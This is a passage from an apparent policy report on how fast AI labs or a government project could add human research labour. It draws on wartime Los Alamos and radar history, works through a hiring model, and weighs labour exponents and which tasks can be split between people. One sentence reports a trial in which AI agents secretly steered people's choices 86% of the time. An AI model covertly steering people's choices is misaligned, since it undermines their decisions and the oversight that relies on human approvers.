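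### Redirecting Los Alamos in August 1944

In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that Los Alamos could not use reactor-made plutonium in the gun-type bomb it had mainly been planning, which fired one piece of nuclear material into another. The plutonium released so many neutrons by itself that the chain reaction would start before the pieces had fully come together. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives compress the plutonium from all sides much faster.

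In August, Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory. He created one division under Bacher to study the physics of implosion and another under the chemist George Kistiakowsky to develop the explosives. He built both largely from existing groups. The theoretical division kept its structure but assigned its members to help particular experimental teams and attend their meetings. Giving up the plutonium gun also freed people, including chemists who had been trying to meet its strict purity requirements.

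The change was easier because a small group had been working on implosion since 1943. Implosion was at first a backup in case the gun design failed, and the physicist Seth Neddermeyer was almost alone in thinking it the better method. The laboratory therefore had some experts and early results when it needed them. A frontier lab that funds several research directions has a similar reserve, though it would have to pay for some work it never uses.

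Los Alamos also kept recruiting. Bacher and others looked for staff at other Manhattan District sites, and in November Oppenheimer began discussing a partnership with a rocket group at Caltech that had nearly finished its own project. The group had practical experience of weapons engineering and its own laboratories and test sites, so it could take over parts of the work without moving to New Mexico. By the spring of 1945, the two organizations agreed that they didn't understand each other's responsibilities and needed better communication. They set up a liaison office, a teletype link and regular flights.

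Los Alamos tested an implosion bomb on 16 July 1945, 11 months after the reorganization. The staff was growing throughout, so the effects of transfers are hard to separate from those of recruitment. But existing staff could start on the new problem almost at once, while a chemist at another site had to agree to come, move and find somewhere to live.

### Time to the first results

| Laboratory | Result | Time after opening |
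|---|---|---|
| Radiation Laboratory | Experimental radar detects an aircraft, early 1941 | About 3 months |
| Los Alamos | Chain reaction in a small test reactor, May 1944 | 13 months |
| Los Alamos | Test of an implosion bomb, July 1945 | 27 months |

The Radiation Laboratory got its first result quickly because British scientists had already invented the cavity magnetron, which produced powerful microwaves, and the laboratory's physicists only had to build a radar around it. A few dozen people did this in a few months, before the laboratory had grown much.

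Radar took longer to affect the war. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which continues some of the Radiation Laboratory's work, reports that German submarines sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942. In September and October 1943 they sank only nine, while aircraft carrying the laboratory's radar destroyed 25 submarines. Radar was not the only reason, since the Allies also had more escorts and better intelligence by then. Still, the laboratory had helped put a new technology into wide use within three years. According to MIT News, it eventually created more than 100 radar systems. A much larger staff was surely more useful for developing that many systems than for building the first prototype.

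Los Alamos could not test a bomb until factories elsewhere had produced enough nuclear material, so much of its delay had little to do with staff numbers. AI researchers may face a similar wait for chips and training runs, although they can do many smaller experiments in the meantime.

### What a government-led AI project could copy

A government could move whole teams, as Los Alamos did, and would probably get useful work from them sooner than from the same number of separate recruits. If it combined several frontier labs, they would also stop bidding against each other. The field would have no more researchers than before, but they could share results and compute, and would no longer repeat each other's experiments.

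The government could also give the project priority for equipment. By 1945, Los Alamos could use its highest purchasing priority to appeal to the top government officials in charge of war production and have goods delivered by special plane. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can put orders for national defence ahead of private ones. That could get chips to a government AI project faster than a company could buy them.

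The same law excludes employment contracts, so it would not let the president order researchers to join. The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973, and Congress would have to pass a law to start again. A draft of young men would also be a poor way to find experienced AI researchers, many of whom are women, foreign citizens or too old. The government could still persuade companies to release staff, as Conant did, but the researchers would have to agree.

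Pay would be a bigger obstacle than it was in 1943, when a professor might be able to keep his old salary. A government project could avoid large pay cuts by leaving researchers on their companies' payrolls and reimbursing the companies. There is a precedent for having an outside organization employ the staff, since the University of California ran Los Alamos under a government contract. At Anthropic's average cost of $1.3 million per employee, a workforce the size of Los Alamos's in May 1945 would cost about $2.9 billion a year. The US government could afford this, but part of that cost is company shares, which it could not easily replace.

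The wartime government also had a common enemy and a purpose that most scientists accepted. Researchers today might refuse to work on a military AI project, or leave for a lab in another country. Foreign citizens could have trouble getting clearance, which would exclude some of the best candidates. But a secret project can include people from abroad. At Los Alamos, a British mission of about 20 scientists joined nearly all the divisions. A US-led AI project could invite allied researchers, including those at Google DeepMind in London, but their governments would probably want a share in the results.

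## A worked example: one year of emergency hiring at a single lab

The wartime laboratories had government help with recruiting. A frontier lab acting alone would have to find its own recruits and train them with its own staff. A simple calculation shows roughly how much research the lab would gain in a year.

The inputs are illustrative round numbers. At month 0, a lab with 1,000 experienced researchers decides to expand. From month 3, 100 recruits arrive each month. Each recruit's productivity rises linearly from zero to that of an experienced researcher over six months, during which the recruit takes up 20% of one experienced researcher's time. Nobody leaves, and the lab does no other hiring.

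### Headcount and usable labour

At any point, the usable research labour is the original 1,000 researchers, plus the work of the recruits, minus the time spent training them. This table shows each monthly intake at months 6 and 12, measured in experienced researchers:

| Arrived in month | Work at month 6 | Training cost at month 6 | Work at month 12 | Training cost at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
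| 3 | 50 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 33 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 17 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 | – | – | 83 | 20 |
| 8 | – | – | 67 | 20 |
| 9 | – | – | 50 | 20 |
| 10 | – | – | 33 | 20 |
| 11 | – | – | 17 | 20 |
| 12 | – | – | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 650 | 120 |

Usable labour is therefore 1,000 + 100 − 80 = 1,020 at month 6 and 1,000 + 650 − 120 = 1,530 at month 12. The same sum for every month gives:

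| Month | Headcount | Usable labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 980 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 977 |
| 5 | 1,300 | 990 |
| 6 | 1,400 | 1,020 |
| 7 | 1,500 | 1,067 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 1,130 |
| 9 | 1,700 | 1,230 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 1,330 |
| 11 | 1,900 | 1,430 |
| 12 | 2,000 | 1,530 |

Each recruit takes about two and a half months to make up for the time spent on training. By month 6, the recruits have done 117 researcher-months of work, but their colleagues have lost 120, so the lab has gained nothing from six months of recruiting. Over the year it gains about 1,480 researcher-months, or 12% of the 12,000 that the original staff would have worked.

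From month 8, the lab always has 600 people in training, which takes the equivalent of 120 experienced researchers working full time. Spread evenly across the original staff, this is 12% of each person's week. If the training fell on a core group of 100, it would take more time than they have. The lab would have to excuse the people who choose its research directions from most of the training work, even though recruits could learn the most from them.

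Some of these inputs are optimistic. Few labs have added 100 researchers a month, and the single hire in the example at the start of this report began work at month 5. If the first intake also started at month 5, usable labour at month 12 would be 1,330. If instead the original staff left at Anthropic's estimated rate of 11% a year, usable labour would be about 1,420. This worked example also compares hiring with no hiring, but a lab that already doubles its research staff every year would get these gains without an emergency.

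### From labour to research output

We can convert labour into research output by raising it to a labour exponent. Kwa's note for METR gives a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.35, while the AI Futures Model uses 0.5 for coding labour.

| | Change in labour per human-only task | Output, exponent 0.1 | Output, exponent 0.35 | Output, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, month 3 | −2% | −0.2% | −0.7% | −1% |
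| Hiring, month 6 | +2% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1% |
| Hiring, month 9 | +23% | +2% | +8% | +11% |
| Hiring, month 12 | +53% | +4% | +16% | +24% |
| f rises from 0.90 to 0.95, no hiring | +100% | +7% | +27% | +41% |

The figures for month 12 describe the pace of research at the end of the year. The pace is slower for most of the year, so with an exponent of 0.35, total output over the twelve months rises by about 4%, or about two weeks of research at the old pace. With the other exponents, the lab gains between four days and three weeks.

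Interviews with AI researchers give some independent support for exponents in this range. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined that every employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in thinking would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. If the exponent were constant, these guesses would put it between about 0.10 and 0.44. But thinking faster avoids many of the problems of coordinating more people, so the same increase in headcount alone would probably achieve less. The interviews also took place in March 2024, before agents did much of the coding, and Forethought found the five people through its own professional contacts.

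Raising the automated share, f, from 0.90 to 0.95 does more than the year of hiring, because it doubles the labour available for each human-only task. Raising f to about 0.935 would be enough to match the hiring. The gap is wider in Tadepalli's baseline, where raising f to 0.95 increases the ceiling on research capacity almost sixfold, while the hiring increases it by 53%.

The comparison depends on how quickly automation advances. If the human-only share halves every seven months, as Tadepalli estimates, labour per task rises 3.3-fold in a year. OpenAI's success rates imply slower automation, which would raise labour per task by about 84%, still more than hiring does in the example. A lab can do both, and the gains multiply. With f at 0.95 and usable labour at 1,530, each human-only task has about three times as much labour as before.

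### Changing one input at a time

| Change | Usable labour, month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 | Output at month 12, exponent 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 1,020 | 1,230 | 1,530 | +16% |
| AI assistants halve ramp-up to three months | 980 | 1,140 | 1,440 | 1,740 | +21% |
| Lab also acquires a team of 200 in month 1 | 1,007 | 1,147 | 1,430 | 1,730 | +21% |
| Lab also moves 100 of its engineers a month into research in months 0 to 2 | 1,020 | 1,230 | 1,530 | 1,830 | +24% |
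| Recruits reach only half of normal productivity | 980 | 970 | 1,055 | 1,205 | +7% |

*Faster ramp-up* helps from about month 6 and also shortens how long each recruit needs training. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an employee says colleagues used to ask one another for small favours, such as help getting a script to run, and now ask Claude instead. If AI assistants reduced only these interruptions, halving the staff time spent on training but leaving ramp-up time unchanged, usable labour at month 12 would rise from 1,530 to 1,590. Most of the benefit of faster ramp-up comes from recruits becoming useful sooner, rather than from reduced training.

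We assume that *an acquired team* needs the same training as individual recruits, which may be too pessimistic if its members already work well together. If the 200 people replaced the first two monthly intakes instead of adding to them, the month 6 figure would rise from 1,020 to 1,103, but the month 12 figure would still be 1,530.

*Reassigned engineers* bring the whole schedule forward by three months because they don't have to be recruited. The calculation uses the same six-month ramp-up for them as for outsiders, which may be too long for people who already know the lab's tools.

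*Weaker recruits* are a serious problem in the first half of the year because they take as much time to train as anyone else, and usable labour is still below 1,000 at month 7. The calculation also assumes that two researchers at half productivity can replace one at full productivity. Tadepalli rejects this assumption for AI research because it implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If only exceptional researchers can do the scarce work, weaker recruits add nothing to it, and the +7% is too high.

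*Fixed experiment compute* is already built into the output figures, but the exponents assume that extra researchers can get more out of the same chips. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of compute and the chips were already fully in use, adding labour equivalent to 530 researchers would not increase output. One researcher Forethought interviewed said there was already a backlog of tasks waiting to run. Others noted that coding accounts for most of the cost of small experiments, so more people could at least have tested more small ideas. That advantage has probably shrunk now that agents write most of the code.

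If the lab expanded its compute by 53% to match its labour, output in Kwa's model would rise by 41% to 53%, rather than 4% to 16%. Compute would take a little over five months to grow by 53% at the 2.6-fold annual rate that Kwa assumes. A lab can also move compute between uses quickly. In August 2026, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, the computing capacity for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. A lab could presumably find chips for its recruits, but it would have to take them from other projects.

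### Which human tasks divide between people

Some tasks are divisible, meaning that twice as many people can do them in about half the time. Others are indivisible because they consist of one decision or a sequence of steps that can't overlap. Using a single exponent for all human work ignores this difference.

Checking agents' work can largely be divided among people. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 alerts when human reviewers can handle about 50 a week. Clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks, or 50 with twice as many equally capable reviewers. They think review teams could not expand quickly enough during such an incident, so the extra reviewers would need to be in place beforehand. Steering agents is also easy to divide, since each person can supervise a different set. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully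 in the six months to July 2026 needed at least one human intervention.

Agents may also take over divisible work next. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents. People would still have had to find the rest, but a recruit hired mainly to review code could lose much of that job within a year.

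By contrast, adding a tenth approver for a large training run doesn't speed up the decision, because someone still has to understand the plan, weigh the cost and the risks, and decide. It may even slow the decision down if all ten have to agree. More people could still make the decision better. In a trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. An approver with the time and expertise to examine a proposal independently might catch a bad one, which matters for safety.

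Divisibility also depends on how many decisions are waiting. If agents on 50 small projects all need approval from the same five people, another five qualified approvers could halve the queue. The same hires would do little to speed up a single flagship run. Some of the time agents now spend waiting for human input is probably due to queues like this, and hiring could shorten them if the recruits have enough judgement to make the decisions.

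Choosing research directions is harder to classify. In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. A thousand more researchers would not have made choosing that problem much faster. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so people had to decide whether to pursue it.

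However, a larger group of good researchers could choose more problems to pursue at once. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to recognize when a crash programme could produce human-level AI, argues that money speeds up research more when there are several promising approaches to try in parallel. Money helps less when each step depends on the previous one or when a test is inherently slow. A lab that is unsure how to improve its models may therefore gain more from extra research leaders than one that knows what to build next and is waiting for a training run to finish.

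### How much of the remaining work is divisible

No published estimate covers how easily AI research tasks can be divided among several people. The closest is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than 60 tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A second rating for divisibility would be useful, because hiring could speed up tasks that are hard to automate but easy to divide.

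A small project gives some idea of how people spend their time once AI agents produce the content. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) breaks down about 80 hours of researchers' time over ten days, during which agents wrote multiple-choice questions. The researchers spent 52.5% of that time building and running the software, 12.5% preparing data, and 35% framing the problem, designing the evaluation, and checking and interpreting results.

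Suppose that the software and data work divides perfectly, the other 35% doesn't divide at all, and the steps happen in sequence. With 53% more labour, the human work then speeds up by

1 / (0.35 + 0.65/1.53) ≈ 1.29

or 29%. However many people the lab hired, it could never go more than 2.9 times as fast. If agents later took over most of the software work, so that 80% of what people did was indivisible, the same hiring would speed it up by only 7%. Extra staff may therefore be least useful at the point in a takeoff when human work holds research back the most.

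These percentages are rough. One pilot project is weak evidence about a frontier lab, and some of the 35% was spot-checking, which people can share. But *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which presents a system for automating research projects, also argues that human expertise is most valuable at a small number of important decisions. In one mode, the system requests human input at six, including the choice of hypothesis and the design of the experiment. It can also learn to pause more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overruled it. If frontier research works the same way, a lab needs people who can make those decisions well more than it needs extra staff at every stage.

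Labs could get better evidence from their own staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes software that would record how researchers divide their time between tasks such as reading papers, directing agents and reviewing the agents' work. Someone would still have to write the software and protect employees' privacy. A lab could then test whether adding staff to the most time-consuming tasks shortened them. A lab that did this before a takeoff would know which people to hire.

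### Hiring before the acceleration begins

The simplest way to avoid the delay is to hire early. In the example, the last recruits arrive 12 months after the decision and become fully productive six months later. If the lab had made the same decision 18 months before AI progress accelerated, it would start the critical year with usable labour of 2,000. It would gain 12,000 researcher-months over that year, about eight times the gain from emergency hiring. With an exponent of 0.35, output would be 27% higher from the first day.

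At Anthropic's average cost of about $1.3 million per employee, the recruits would cost about $1.1 billion before the acceleration began. In that time, they would do about 6,300 researcher-months of work, after subtracting time spent on training. The spending is a small risk for a lab that can already afford to hire faster, and if the acceleration came later than expected, the lab would still have a larger and more experienced staff.

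Timing the expansion is harder. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations that by mid-2028 AI will automate AI research projects that take months. A lab that decided to expand in December 2026 would have usable labour of 1,840 by March 2028 and 2,000 by June. Progress would probably accelerate before either milestone, so the lab might be somewhat late. It would also be hiring for jobs that agents might take over soon afterwards.

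An early start is most valuable for work that depends on judgement. Six months may be enough to learn a lab's code, but Zhou and Mockus found that software developers' productivity on harder tasks was still rising after three years. An extra year would also let a lab see which recruits choose good experiments and give those people more responsibility before the decisions become urgent.

A lab could prepare without increasing its headcount by letting product engineers spend six months in research and then return to their old teams. If 300 of them had done this and remembered enough to work at full productivity, the lab could call them back at month 0 and have usable labour of 1,300 immediately. In the basic example, the lab doesn't reach that level through outside hiring until nearly month 10.
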